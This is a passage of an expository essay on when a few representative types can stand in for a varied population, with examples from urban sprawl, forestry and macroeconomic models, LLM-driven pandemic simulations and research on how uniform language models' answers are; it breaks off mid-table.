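A simplified example shows why that might affect sprawl. Suppose households score a location by a weighted average of nearness and beauty. A plain plot near the centre scores 0.9 for nearness and 0.2 for beauty, and a beautiful plot far away scores 0.3 and 0.9. A household prefers the near plot if it puts more than about 54 per cent of its weight on nearness. If a group puts an average of 60 per cent on nearness, a single type with that average weight always chooses the near plot. But if the members' weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, 27 per cent of them choose the distant plot. Later arrivals who want similar neighbours then have a reason to follow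 them.

Brown and Robinson found that adding heterogeneity significantly affected both sprawl and clustering. In the University of Waterloo's *Spatial Land Use Change and Ecological Effects (SLUCE)*, Robinson reports that variability in preferences increased sprawl. The teaching guide calls the group-mean case "categorization without variability", so this result suggests that a model with seven fixed types would predict too compact a city. It does not show how much less error seven types would produce than one average household. Robinson also reports that generalist households, those without a strong preference for one feature, ended up most satisfied on average. A model that makes everyone a generalist might therefore overestimate how well the city suits its residents.

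Robinson later repeated the work with a different co-author in *Replication of an agent-based model using the Replication Standard* (Zhang and Robinson, 2021). They rebuilt the model and reproduced the relationships among its results. They also found and corrected problems in the original, and the corrected results supported the same qualitative conclusions. They list the publication of all the original output among the challenges of comparing the two versions statistically, so the replication supports the direction of the effect more strongly than its size.

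Related models suggest that a modeller does not have to preserve every difference. Filatova, Parker and van der Veen, in *Introducing preference heterogenity into a monocentric urban model*, found that differences in how much people value proximity were enough by themselves to make a city expand. Huang (2013), in *Exurban land cover and land market evolution*, found that differences in preferences mattered most for where development happened, while differences in budgets had prominent effects on social and economic outcomes. These relationships became more complicated as Huang added more features of a real land market. A planner who only needs to predict where development will happen might be able to give everyone the same budget, but probably not the same preferences.

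### Foresters in mixed company

Variety can make a system less volatile, as Hotz, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) found for simulated forestry in *Empirical behavioural heterogeneity shapes the dynamics of an agent-based land use model*. They took five types of forestry practitioner from a survey of thirteen European countries and combined them in the proportions found among respondents in the north (Finland, Sweden and Latvia) and the southwest (Spain and Italy).

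| Type | Main characteristics | North | Southwest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmentally Conscious Passives | Strong environmental values, reluctant to change | 17% | 3% |
| Environmental Implementers | Strong environmental values, ignore neighbours | 13% | 25% |
| Traditionalists | Value the environment and local custom | 16% | 5% |
| Maximisers | Focus on income | 21% | 17% |
| Social Satisfiers | Follow what others do | 33% | 51% |

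The simulated landscape is a grid of 101 by 101 cells, each with one manager who uses it intensively, conserves it, or does something in between. Society wants certain amounts of material products, such as timber, and of non-material benefits, such as recreation and biodiversity. Whichever is in short supply becomes more rewarding to provide. At each step, the model selects 5 per cent of the cells for a possible change. A manager switches practices if the advantage exceeds a personal barrier, which depends on the manager's environmental attitude, the practices of nearby managers and resistance to change.

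Hotz and colleagues compared the two mixed populations with populations of a single type and with "rational-choice" managers, who have no barrier and respond only to demand. The rational managers kept overshooting and undershooting demand, while the mixed populations changed more gradually, oscillated less and used more medium-intensity management. When demand for timber was high, only the southwestern mix met demand for both kinds of service. In the other two scenarios, no population fully met demand, and the rational managers supplied the most in total.

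In Granovetter's riot, each person who joins makes rioting more attractive to others, so a varied crowd can keep a chain reaction going. Timber production has the opposite feedback, because a forester who produces more makes it less attractive for others to do the same. If everyone responds to a shortage at the same point, too many people switch to timber, and then too many switch back.

A simple version has 100 foresters, each of whom will produce timber if the number already doing so is below a personal limit. At each step, five randomly chosen foresters reconsider. If everyone's limit is 50, the number of producers keeps moving above and below 50, because at 49 everyone who reconsiders wants to produce and at 51 nobody does. If the limits instead run from 1 to 100, which barely changes the average, the number can settle at exactly 50, because the foresters with limits above 50 want to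 produce and the others don't.

The types also behaved differently depending on which other types were present. In a population of only Environmental Implementers, they initially took up conservation much more than they did in the mixed populations. But widespread conservation makes timber scarce, which creates pressure to produce it again. In most settings, the income-focused Maximisers conserved more of their land than the Implementers did, because they responded readily when conservation was in demand. When demand for timber was high, Maximisers also used more medium-intensity management in the southwestern mix than in the northern mix or by themselves. A modeller who simulated each type separately and then added up the results in the right proportions would miss these effects.

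The comparison with rational managers does not isolate the effect of diversity, because the rational managers are all the same and also lack the attitudes, social influence and resistance to change that the other managers have. Barriers to switching could slow a population down even if everyone had the same ones. The single-type runs are a better comparison, since they use the same decision rule as the mixed runs. Environmentally Conscious Passives changed their practices much more over time alone than in a mixed population. Hotz and colleagues also found that the totals for the mixed populations varied less than the behaviour of the individual types, which suggests that the types' changes partly cancelled out. Giving everyone the average of the five types' parameters, as in Brown and Robinson's homogeneous case, would help separate the effect of diversity from the effect of the decision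 rule.

The five types also have no internal variation. Every Social Satisfier has the same attitude, sensitivity to others and maximum barrier, even though Social Satisfiers make up half the population in the southwestern mix. Hotz and colleagues used their judgement to set these values from survey ratings that ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, rather than measuring them directly. They also placed the types at random across the landscape, but acknowledge that similar managers may in reality live near one another, which could reinforce local habits.

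All five types even share the same critical mass, with social influence favouring a practice only once half of a manager's neighbours use it. Granovetter's riot depended entirely on differences in this threshold between people. Drawing each forester's threshold from a distribution, as Brown and Robinson did with preferences, would test whether five fixed types can reproduce the behaviour of a more varied population.

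## When are a few types enough?

Types failed in the riot and the growing city because they removed differences that drove the result. In other models such differences barely matter, so a modeller can safely leave them out. Economists have worked out when one imagined person gives exactly the right total, and have tested how close two types can come to that total when one person is not enough.

### When one person gives the right total

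Suppose Ann's weekly spending on food is £20 plus 30p of every pound of her income, and Ben's is £50 plus 30p of every pound of his. If Ann's income is £200 a week and Ben's is £400, they spend £80 and £170, or £250 together. Moving £100 from Ben to Ann changes their spending to £110 and £140, but the total is still £250. One imagined shopper who spends £70 plus 30p of every pound of their joint income would spend the same total as Ann and Ben, however the two divided the money.

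Now suppose Ann spends 90p of each extra pound while Ben still spends 30p. Moving £100 from Ben to Ann raises her spending by £90 and lowers his by £30. Their total spending rises by £60 although their joint income is unchanged, so a single representative shopper whose spending depends only on joint income cannot match the total both before and after the transfer.

The economist W. M. Gorman worked out the general rule in 1953. *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* (Jackson and Yariv, 2018) explains that the graph of each person's demand against income must be a straight line, and everybody's lines must be parallel. People can start from different levels of demand, but an extra pound must change everyone's demand by the same amount. *Lecture 0* (Jamilov, 2023) derives the rule by working out when moving money between people leaves total demand unchanged.

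Identical people can still break the rule if their response is not a straight line. Suppose two people each spend all of their first £200 and 40 per cent of anything above it. Together they spend £400 if each has £200, but £340 if one has £100 and the other has £300.

For straight lines, the size of the error has a simple formula. If b is the share of an extra pound that a person spends and d is the change in that person's income, then

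average change in spending = (average b) × (average d) + Cov(b, d)

The average person accounts for only the first term, so a representative is exactly right when the covariance is zero. This happens if everyone has the same b, which is Gorman's case, or if everyone's income changes by the same amount. If Ann and Ben each get £100 more, they spend £120 more between them, and a representative who spends 60p of each extra pound would spend the same amount out of £200. Kirman cites a similar pair of cases from Stoker (1986), in which a representative makes sense if people react only to economy-wide variables or if they all have the same marginal reactions.

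### A representative who disagrees with everyone

Kirman considered such conditions too special to justify the representative agent. Making people more alike doesn't do much to justify it either. He and Koch showed in 1986 that people with identical preferences and almost identical incomes can still produce almost any pattern of total demand.

A representative who fits today's totals may also stop fitting after a policy change. Kirman's example is a rule limiting how much investors can borrow to buy shares. The rule affects only some investors, so the representative whose choices matched the market before the rule no longer matches it afterwards.

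A representative who always gets the totals right can still disagree with everyone. Suppose Ann and Ben always have equal incomes, which they spend on books and other things. Ann spends £80 on books whatever they cost. Ben spends £80 on other things and the rest on books. Together they always spend exactly half of their joint income on books. A single shopper who does this would, with textbook preferences, rank bundles by the number of books multiplied by the value of the other things.

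At first each of them has £100 and a book costs £1. Later each has £300 and a book costs £10, while other prices stay the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80 books, £20 of other things | 8 books, £220 of other things |
| Ben | 20 books, £80 of other things | 22 books, £80 of other things |
| Representative | 100 books, £100 of other things | 30 books, £300 of other things |
| Representative's score | 10,000 | 9,000 |

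Ben is better off because he has two more books and as much of everything else. Ann has lost 72 books and gained £200 of other things. If x books are worth 80 × ln(x) pounds to her, which is what makes her spend £80 on them at any price, losing the 72 books is equivalent to losing £184, so she is better off too. The representative nevertheless prefers the earlier situation. The totals show that there are 70 fewer books, but not that the person who gave up books had a good substitute. Kirman credits the first numerical example of this kind to Jerison (1984).

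Jackson and Yariv approach the problem through the formulas that modellers use for people's preferences. A typical formula V(x, a) gives the utility (a numerical measure of satisfaction) of an allocation x to a person with a characteristic a, such as caution about risk. The modeller then picks one value, ā, for the representative. If group i has a share λᵢ of the population, Jackson and Yariv require

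V(Σ λᵢxᵢ, ā) = Σ λᵢV(xᵢ, aᵢ)

so that the representative's utility from the average allocation equals the average of everyone's utilities. They prove that, when people have separate allocations, this can hold for every possible set of allocations only if V(x, a) = c·x + h(a). Utility must rise in a straight line, at the same rate for everyone. Almost no model with a representative agent uses such a formula, because it leaves out caution about risk and the declining value of extra consumption.

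The requirement is weaker when people share a single reward, but common formulas still fail to meet it. For example, two people might have relative risk aversion, a standard measure of caution, of 0.2 and 0.8. If their utilities count equally, the pair's risk aversion is 0.5 for a reward of 1 but only 0.24 for a reward of 100, so no single level of risk aversion describes the pair at both rewards.

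This theorem is about exact representation, so it does not distinguish a model that is wrong by 1 per cent from one that is wrong by 90 per cent. Measuring the errors requires building the detailed model and comparing it with the simple one.

### Two types of household

*Heterogeneity and Aggregate Fluctuations* (Debortoli and Galí, 2025) compares a standard model of interest rates and output that has many different households with one that has a single representative household. In the full model, each household's income rises and falls at random, and nobody can insure against this. In the first version, where no household ever reaches its borrowing limit, the representative household model does well. When interest rates change, output in the two models has a correlation of 0.97, although it is 1.22 times as volatile in the full model. The simpler model does well because changes in risk mostly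 affect how much poor households save as a precaution, and those households account for little of total consumption.

The next version has a tighter borrowing limit, which about 30 per cent of households have reached at any time. Economists call these households "hand-to-mouth" because they spend every extra pound at once. Debortoli and Galí compare this version with a model with only two types: 30 per cent who are always hand-to-mouth and 70 per cent who save and borrow freely.

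The usual two-type model, in which hand-to-mouth households earn average wages and own no shares, approximates the full model poorly. Debortoli and Galí report that the immediate effect of an interest rate cut on output is almost three times as large in the two-type model as in the full model. Rognlie (2024), in *Comment on "Heterogeneity and Aggregate Fluctuations"*, reports an even larger gap, of 3.5 per cent against 0.6 per cent. Better technology also reduces output in the two-type model, but increases it slightly in the full model.

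Rognlie explains the exaggerated response to interest rates with a calculation. In this economy, an extra £1 of output raises wages by £3 and lowers profits by £2. Hand-to-mouth households are 30 per cent of the population and earn average wages, so they receive 0.3 × £3, or 90p. They spend all of it, which creates more output, of which they again receive 90 per cent, and so on. This multiplies the initial change by 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10.

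Debortoli and Galí kept two types but changed the hand-to-mouth type to resemble the households at the borrowing limit in the full model. This type now has 56 per cent of average labour productivity, receives 78 per cent of the average dividend, and pays interest on a permanent debt. Its share of an extra £1 of output is 0.3 × (0.56 × £3 − 0.78 × £2), or less than 4p, and the multiplier falls from 10 to about 1.04.

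The revised model follows the full one closely. After interest-rate shocks, the correlation between their outputs is almost 1 and their volatilities differ by a factor of 1.10. After technology shocks, the correlation is 0.998 but the volatilities differ by a factor of 1.97, although both models predict tiny effects. Wieland (2024) points out in *Comment* that this close match means changes in the number and identity of households at the limit hardly matter for these shocks. The effects depend instead on how much wages, dividends and interest rates affect the constrained households.

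There is also a case in which no differences between households affect output at all. Every version of the model shares the equation

πₜ = βEₜ[πₜ₊₁] + κ(yₜ − yₜⁿ)

where π is inflation, E[πₜ₊₁] is expected inflation, y is output and yⁿ is the output the economy would have if firms could change prices freely. (β and κ are positive constants, and output is in logarithms.) If the central bank keeps inflation at exactly zero, now and in future, y must equal yⁿ. Debortoli and Galí assume that differences between households don't affect yⁿ, so output is the same with one household, two types or a full distribution. Under a more ordinary policy, which raises interest rates when inflation or output rises, the models' paths for output are already hard to tell apart.

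### Would two types pass a harder test?

Rognlie thinks the close fit is partly accidental. He used Debortoli and Galí's own models to calculate instead how much extra output a pound of government spending eventually produces. That amount depends on how quickly the government repays the money it borrows. The table gives the total extra output per pound, with later output discounted.

| How the government pays | One household | Two types | Full distribution |
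|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes at once | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Debt repaid in about 2.5 years on average | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Debt repaid in about 10 years on average | 1.00 | 0.79 | 2.44 |

Debortoli and Galí tested the first two cases. In the second, the two-type and full models nearly agree because two differences between them happen to cancel. With slower repayment, the results of the two-type and full models fall on opposite sides of the one-household model's result.

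The two-type model gets spending wrong after the first few months. In it, hand-to-mouth households spend a payment immediately and savers keep almost all of theirs forever. The full model also has households that build up a cushion and gradually spend it. Immediate spending is similar in the two models, but after ten quarters the average household has spent 69 per cent of a payment in the full model, compared with 34 per cent in the two-type model. The figure of 2.44 depends on the central bank holding the real interest rate fixed throughout, and a central bank that resisted inflation would probably reduce the gap.

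Interest-rate shocks are also an easy test for a two-type model. Rognlie cites a 2015 result by Werning: if everyone's income rises in proportion to output, and two more technical conditions hold, all three kinds of model predict the same response of total consumption to interest rates. Agreement after an interest-rate cut is therefore weak evidence that two types would be enough for other shocks.

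It isn't clear which model better describes real spending. Wieland lists nine studies of what people do with unexpected money, and seven find no further spending in the period after people receive it, as the two-type model predicts. Rognlie replies that several such studies are too imprecise to detect gradual spending. In one, people received €300, and the confidence interval for their total spending over nine months ran from −€200 to €500. He gives more weight to Norwegian lottery records, which show winners still spending the money in later years. His criticism of the imprecise studies is persuasive, but it mostly leaves the question open rather than settling it in favour of the full model.

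Wieland objects on practical grounds that the figures of 56 and 78 per cent came from solving the full model, so the two types give the modeller an explanation but save no work. The types become harder to design when households make more decisions, such as whether to buy a car. For a real population, a survey of wages, debts and shareholdings could supply some of the figures instead of the full model.

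### A stand-in with impossible preferences

Yes-or-no choices cause a different problem. In *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, An, Chang and Kim (2008) simulated households with identical preferences but different productivity and savings. These households could not fully insure against bad luck, and each either worked fixed hours or did not work. An, Chang and Kim then tried to explain the economy's total consumption, hours and wages as the choices of a single household.

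The estimated parameter γ measures how reluctant a household is to change its hours when wages change. Every simulated household had a γ of 2.5, but in long samples the estimates for the single household ranged from about −0.24 to −0.01. A negative γ describes a household that often works longer when pay is low. A statistical test rejected the single-household model in 98 per cent of the long samples.

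The stand-in worked much better when only one of the two complications was present. If households could choose their hours freely, the estimates of γ were between 2.6 and 2.8. Everybody then adjusts a little, and their consumption tends to move together. If households had to work fixed hours but had full insurance, a single stand-in household again described the totals well. But its γ was about 0.8, which made it about three times as responsive to wages as any of the simulated households, so it was misleading as a description of individuals.

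With both complications, a household works only if its savings are below a cut-off, and the cut-off moves with the economy. Total hours worked depend on how many households are near the cut-off, which can't be inferred from average consumption and wages. Individual thresholds therefore disrupt the relationship between the totals, even though households in this economy don't wait for others to act, as people do in Granovetter's riot. An, Chang and Kim tested only a single representative household, and two types might have done better.

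### How many types, and which ones?

In *Automatic Calibration of Dynamic and Heterogeneous Parameters in Agent-based Model*, Kim, Yun and Moon (2019) varied the number of household types in a simulation of the South Korean housing market with 10,000 households. They clustered the households by region, income, savings, debts and housing, then searched for the settings that best reproduced official figures for apartment prices, sales and leases. One setting, "Willing to Pay", is the largest share of its assets that a household will raise for a home. Another, "Purchase Rate", is the probability that certain households try to buy instead of renting. The table shows the average percentage error when the settings could differ between clusters.

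| Setting that varied | 1 cluster | 2 clusters | 8 clusters | About 15 or 16 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to Pay | 20.0% | 10.9% | 10.7% | 12.5% |
| Purchase Rate | 20.4% | 17.8% | 14.5% | 12.5% |
| Both | 19.6% | 10.6% | 11.4% | 10.7% |

Adding clusters kept improving the fit for Purchase Rate, except at four, where it got slightly worse. For Willing to Pay, almost all the improvement came from splitting the households into two clusters. Extra clusters can't make the best possible fit worse, since they could all have the same setting, but they make that fit harder for the computer to find. Kim, Yun and Moon measured the error on the same figures they used to choose the settings, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other years.

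*Automatic Calibration Framework of Agent-Based Models for Dynamic and Heterogeneous Parameters* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2022), a short later paper, gives an example of a useful division. The best value of the Willing to Pay parameter was 0.9 for a cluster of renters and 0.3 for a cluster of owners. Renters want a home of their own, so this difference directly affects how many sales take place.

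### Conditions for relying on types

A modeller should choose types by what drives the outcome. To predict how total spending responds to a change in income, the modeller should separate people by how much of an extra pound they spend and by how much their income will change. If everyone within each type is alike in either respect, the covariance between the two is zero within types, and the types give the right total as long as each person's spending responds linearly to income. Debortoli and Galí's two-type models have the same number of hand-to-mouth households, but only one of the models gives those households roughly the right exposure to wages, profits and debt.

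The quantity being predicted should also be a total, such as output. In the full model, households reach the borrowing limit and later recover, whereas in the two-type model the same 30 per cent of households stay in debt forever. The two-type model therefore cannot show how long a family stays poor, though it can predict output well. Debortoli and Galí note that even when zero inflation makes output identical in every model, the distribution of consumption and the real interest rate can differ. Rognlie adds that strict control of inflation will not generally be the best policy when households differ.

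Within each type, responses should be roughly linear over the range of changes the modeller cares about. Debortoli and Galí's method makes the response to an economy-wide shock proportional to its size, so a shock ten times as large has ten times the effect. This is reasonable for small changes in interest rates. But in a severe recession, many savers might reach their borrowing limit and start behaving like the other type. The close fit between the models is no evidence about what would happen then.

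Finally, thresholds should have little effect on the total, though individuals may still have them. Kirman describes how sudden changes in individual demand can add up to a smooth total if people switch at different prices. But everyone in a type switches at once, which can create a jump that the real population would not have. The risk is greater when one person's switch leads others to switch too.

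A modeller can check some of this by adding types until the answer stops changing. In Willing to Pay, it nearly stopped changing after two clusters. This check is unreliable when thresholds matter. In Granovetter's riot model, fifty average types gave the same wrong answer as five.

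## What happens when a language model plays the types?

In the housing and household models above, the modeller had to specify how each type behaves, such as how much of an extra pound it spends. Chopra and colleagues instead used a large language model (LLM) to generate each type's behaviour in their pandemic simulation of New York's 8.4 million residents. They call these types "LLM archetypes".

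### Four hundred questions for a city

The modeller first groups everyone who would get the same prompt. If the prompt mentioned only age and gender, each combination of the two would be a type. Ages and incomes come in bands, as in the census data, which limits the number of combinations.

The modeller then sends each type's prompt to the language model M times and counts the yeses. For type k, the estimated probability of an action, such as going to work, is

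p(k) = (number of yeses) / M

Finally, the simulation draws each resident's action separately, using the probability for that resident's type. If two of three answers are yes, each resident of that type has a two-thirds chance of working that week.

The number of queries depends on the number of types, the number of actions and M, but not on the city's population. With M = 3, Chopra and colleagues needed about 400 queries to give every resident one weekly decision about work. That is about 133 different prompts, or one for every 63,000 residents.

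Three answers give a very coarse estimate, because the share of yeses can only be 0, one-third, two-thirds or 1. If the model has a 90 per cent chance of answering yes to a prompt, all three answers will agree 73 per cent of the time, and all 63,000 people will then do the same thing. The problem is worse for rare actions. If the chance of a yes is 1 per cent, about 630 of the 63,000 people should act, but 97 per cent of the time nobody will, and almost all the rest of the time about 21,000 will. These errors tend to cancel out across many types and repeated runs, but they can badly distort the results for one group in a single run.

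Most of the results come from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, so its particular answers are mainly of historical interest. When Chopra and colleagues compared one, three and six queries per type, GPT-3.5 did much better with more queries. They suggest that averaging reduces the effect of biased answers. Finer probabilities may also have helped, since six answers allow seven possible values, while three allow only four.

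### The results for New York

Chopra and colleagues first checked whether the simulated residents' willingness to work rose and fell with real employment between December 2020 and March 2021. The correlation with official figures increased when they added case numbers to the prompt, and again when they added stimulus payments. It was positive in three of the five boroughs, and those three have about 5 million residents in total.

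This is weak evidence. If each borough's correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, at least three of the five would be positive half the time. A correlation also doesn't measure levels, so a simulation with half the right number of workers could still have a correlation of 1. The improvement with fuller prompts is more encouraging, because it suggests the model's answers contained some information about how people respond to circumstances.

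The main experiment connected these decisions to an epidemic and a labour market. Infected residents could pass on the virus unless they isolated, and the case numbers went into the next round of prompts. Chopra and colleagues compared three versions of the simulation. Two used a language model and were allowed 300 queries per step. They fitted each version to past data, then forecast infections for 16 weeks and unemployment for 80 weeks.

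| Version | Agents simulated | Unemployment error | Infection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model types | 8.4 million | 24.6 | 95 |
| Hand-written rules | 8.4 million | 41.1 | 2,915 |
| A separate query for each agent | 300, scaled up | 57.0 | 4,312 |

These are mean squared errors, which exaggerate large gaps. Their square roots give typical errors of about 10, 54 and 66 for infections, and about 5.0, 6.4 and 7.5 for unemployment. The types did best on both measures, but their advantage over the rules was far greater for infections.

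### Did types beat individuals?

The version with types forecast better in the table, but the individually prompted version had only 300 agents, each standing for 28,000 New Yorkers. One infected agent therefore added 28,000 cases, and if the virus happened to die out among the 300 agents, it died out across the whole city. Chopra and colleagues conclude that population size matters, and note that even the hand-written rules beat the individually prompted agents. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment can't measure what types lose compared with 8.4 million separately simulated people.

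Running 8.4 million separate queries might not reveal much of a loss either. Residents with the same persona would still get the same prompt, so their answers would come from the same probabilities. Apart from the age and income bands and the coarse estimates, the two methods would produce nearly the same city. Most of the variety disappears earlier, when the modeller writes a prompt that gives only four facts about each person. A better test would simulate the same 10,000 people twice, once as types and once with fuller descriptions and a record of each person's past decisions.

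The comparison with hand-written rules is fairer in one respect, because both versions include the full population, but the rule-based residents had no rule for isolating when cases rose. Adding a rule that made people stay home more often during a wave might have closed much of the gap without a language model.

GPT-3.5's training data may also have included accounts of the months it was helping to forecast, a problem that Chopra and colleagues list among the method's limitations. They suggest developing ways to restrict a model's knowledge to the period being simulated.

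### Which differences do random draws restore?

Chopra and colleagues anticipate the objection that a type makes all its members behave alike. They answer that each resident draws an action separately, so people of the same type can make different choices. This solves one problem. Unless the model's answers are unanimous, 63,000 people will not all stay at home one week and all go out the next.

Drawing a separate response from the model for each person even restores the full variance of a yes-or-no action, because that variance depends only on the share of people who say yes. But it does not restore stable differences between people. Every member of a type has the same chance of saying yes on each draw, so someone who cannot afford to stay at home is as likely to isolate next week as anyone else of the same type.

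They also ignore that people who live together make decisions together. *Large Population Models* (Chopra, 2025), a paper on the wider research programme, lists this as an open problem. Suppose half of a city's adults isolate and everyone lives in a couple. If couples decide together, someone goes out in half of all homes. If each person decides independently, someone goes out in three-quarters of them, so the virus can enter more homes even though the same number of people are isolating. In homes with four adults, the figure rises from half to 94 per cent.

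Chopra says that independent draws can make the simulated effects of stimulus payments unrealistic, because the payments go to households. This open problem is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that types save computation "without sacrificing behavioral richness".

Leaving facts out of the prompt causes a further loss. The New York simulation records each resident's occupation, but the prompt does not mention it. Chopra and colleagues still used a model fitted to whole boroughs to estimate employment behaviour in individual zip codes. If two zip codes in a borough had the same mix of ages, genders and incomes, their estimates would be the same apart from chance, even if one was full of hospital workers and the other full of waiters.

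*Large Population Models* offers a partial remedy by letting a type also depend on circumstances that change, such as illness, employment or family obligations. People can then move from one type to another, so somebody who loses a job answers as an unemployed person in the next round. This lets past events affect later behaviour, as in Heckman's example of the urns that gain balls, but lasting differences that the prompt leaves out are still missing.

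More detailed types would not cost much. Adding three yes-or-no facts would increase the number of prompts from 133 to 1,064, or about 3,200 queries at three per prompt. Chopra puts the cost of modelling behaviour for 8.4 million agents over 90 steps at $500.

But a longer description doesn't guarantee a different answer. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) tested eight language models on personality, moral reasoning and self-introductions, and found that different personas often converged on similar responses. In one example, two personas that differed in several ways both gave a neutral answer to a socially sensitive question. If this happens to two types in a simulation, their responses no longer reflect the differences between them.

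Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that their types may miss some differences between individuals, and they call for better ways of choosing types and interpolating between them. They also warn that the model's answers can be biased or inconsistent, that yes-or-no actions are simple, and that it is hard to check whether individual agents behave realistically. Their own checks used figures for boroughs and the city, which cannot show whether individual agents do.

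### Starting with real people's contacts

*The Iceberg Index* (2025) uses Large Population Models to simulate 151 million American workers in 923 occupations. Its main output is a skills-based measure of how AI could affect work. It applies the software on a much larger scale but does not test whether language-model types behave like real people.

*Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method to simulate COVID-19 in France. It starts with diaries from a pre-pandemic survey, in which people listed everyone they met on a weekday, with each contact's age and the setting. Every week, a language model receives each diary along with the current restrictions and infection figures, and chooses which contacts the person would keep. The initial differences between people therefore come from real records,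 and the language model only has to adjust them.

Mao and colleagues tried GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 mini. Average daily contacts fell from 12.7 before the pandemic to between 3.2 and 3.7 in the first lockdown, depending on the model. An estimate based on people's recorded movements was 3.4, but there were no direct measurements of contacts over the same period.

They then used GPT-4o mini to make 13 four-week forecasts of hospital admissions in autumn 2020. The average error score was 1,298, compared with 2,443 for a version based on movement data and more than 3,000 for three statistical methods. However, the movement-data version kept contacts fixed at their last observed level, whereas the language model could change them during the forecast. As in New York, some of the improvement may have come simply from letting people react. The language-model version made its largest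 errors when a new lockdown began during the forecast, because it had no information that one was coming.

The model may also have drawn on training data about the real pandemic. Mao and colleagues hid the dates and the name of the disease, and found similar results when they removed more clues or identified the pandemic. This is reassuring, but they accept that only a new epidemic could fully test the method.

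The French study also shows that a nearly correct total can hide errors for particular age groups. One version kept the pre-pandemic pattern of contacts throughout and rescaled it to fit total admissions. Its total was about 2 per cent too high, but it overestimated admissions among adults under 65 by 24 per cent and underestimated them among older people by 10 per cent. With GPT-4o mini's contacts, these group errors fell to 10 and 3 per cent.

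The language models gave different results for who would stop meeting whom. In one week of the second lockdown, adolescents simulated by Gemini 2.5 Flash had 2.7 daily contacts with other adolescents, while the estimate from movement data was 5.6. A researcher's choice of language model could therefore change their conclusion about the role of schools.

The simulation averages contacts within four age groups, which also removes much of the variety in the diaries before the epidemic begins. It gives a sociable 30-year-old and a solitary one the same number of contacts, so it cannot show how a few very sociable people might keep an outbreak going.

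### Which questions can these simulations answer?

Wu and colleagues argue that researchers should limit the claims they make from language model simulations. Their main concern is that a model tends to act as an "average persona", giving typical answers and too few unusual ones. For example, in a game where players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, GPT-4 favoured 33, 50 and 66, as people do, but chose other numbers much less often than people do.

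If a simulation's average matches real people but its spread is too narrow, Wu and colleagues would accept conclusions about general patterns, be cautious about exact proportions, and draw no conclusions from the paths of individual agents. If the average is wrong too, they consider the simulation of little use for learning about real people.

Of the 21 papers reviewed, 18 were limited to general patterns. But nine addressed questions that depend heavily on differences between people, and only four of those nine included checks of both the average and the spread.

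Better study design may not fix the lack of variation. Wu and colleagues found too little variation in studies with two agents and in one with about a million, at low and high temperatures, and with simple and detailed personas. They conclude that the language models themselves are the cause. The studies used models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so researchers would need to test newer models before assuming the problem is permanent.

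Some researchers are more optimistic. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which groups of language-model agents developed shared conventions without being told to, but question whether this reflects how human societies work or patterns in the models' training data. Results can depend on the model and the set-up. One study found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were unusually forgiving in a repeated game of cooperation, while another found that language models could permanently stop cooperating after a single betrayal.

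One of the New York experiments fits within Wu and colleagues' limits if the claim is modest. Chopra and colleagues asked what would have happened if the Delta variant had arrived 30 weeks later, and changed the prompt to say that the pandemic had lasted that much longer. Fewer simulated residents isolated, and the outbreak became more severe. It is plausible that people tire of restrictions and that this increases infections. The size of the effect is much less certain, because it depends on how much one sentence about time changes a language model's responses, and there is no real outbreak to compare it with.

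Wu and colleagues also recommend reporting the variance alongside the average. For yes-or-no actions, this adds no information because the average determines the variance. Researchers could instead measure how often the same simulated person repeats a choice and how often members of a simulated household agree, then compare both figures with records of real people.

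## Do language models give narrower answers than people, and why?

Most of the simulations that Wu and colleagues reviewed asked a language model to play particular people, so the narrow answers might have come from the personas or the set-up. A more direct test is to give a model no persona and repeatedly ask it the same open question, one with no correct answer.

### Fifty answers to one question

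In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had made to GPT-4. They tested more than 70 models on 100 of these requests, such as writing a metaphor about time or a motto for a self-help page, and give detailed results for 25 of the models. Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1.

To compare the answers they used an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If a and b are the lists for two answers, their cosine similarity is

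cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. Fifty answers make 1,225 pairs, and Jiang and colleagues averaged the similarity over all of them.

The average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 for 79 per cent of model-request pairs. Answers to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a range of phone cases. Two Qwen models from Alibaba wrote the same motto word for word. A researcher who combined several models to get a varied sample would therefore gain less variety than the number of models suggests.

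Some of this repetition probably comes from the sampling method. Jiang and colleagues used top-p sampling with a setting of 0.9, which at each step keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 90 per cent of the probability. If three one-word answers have probabilities of 80, 15 and 5 per cent, the first two already reach 95 per cent, so the third never appears. But repetition was still common with min-p sampling at a temperature of 2, where 61 per cent of pairs of answers from the same model scored above 0.8 for similarity.

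In the paper's best-known example, Jiang and colleagues plotted in two dimensions 1,250 metaphors about time from 25 models. They saw two main groups, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

### How similar should two answers be?

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures don't show that models are narrower than people, because Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and a group of them might do so very often. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but did not use the answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

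Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the comparison with unrelated requests. Answers about phone cases and an imaginary religion share no topic, vocabulary or format, so any writer who stays on topic will score far above 0.1. A fairer comparison uses two answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They found such pairs in Jiang and colleagues' own data. The typical similarity was 0.72 for pairs found by clustering the embeddings and 0.70 for pairs found by having a language model, Claude Fable 5, label the idea in each answer.

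| Pairs of answers to the same request | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
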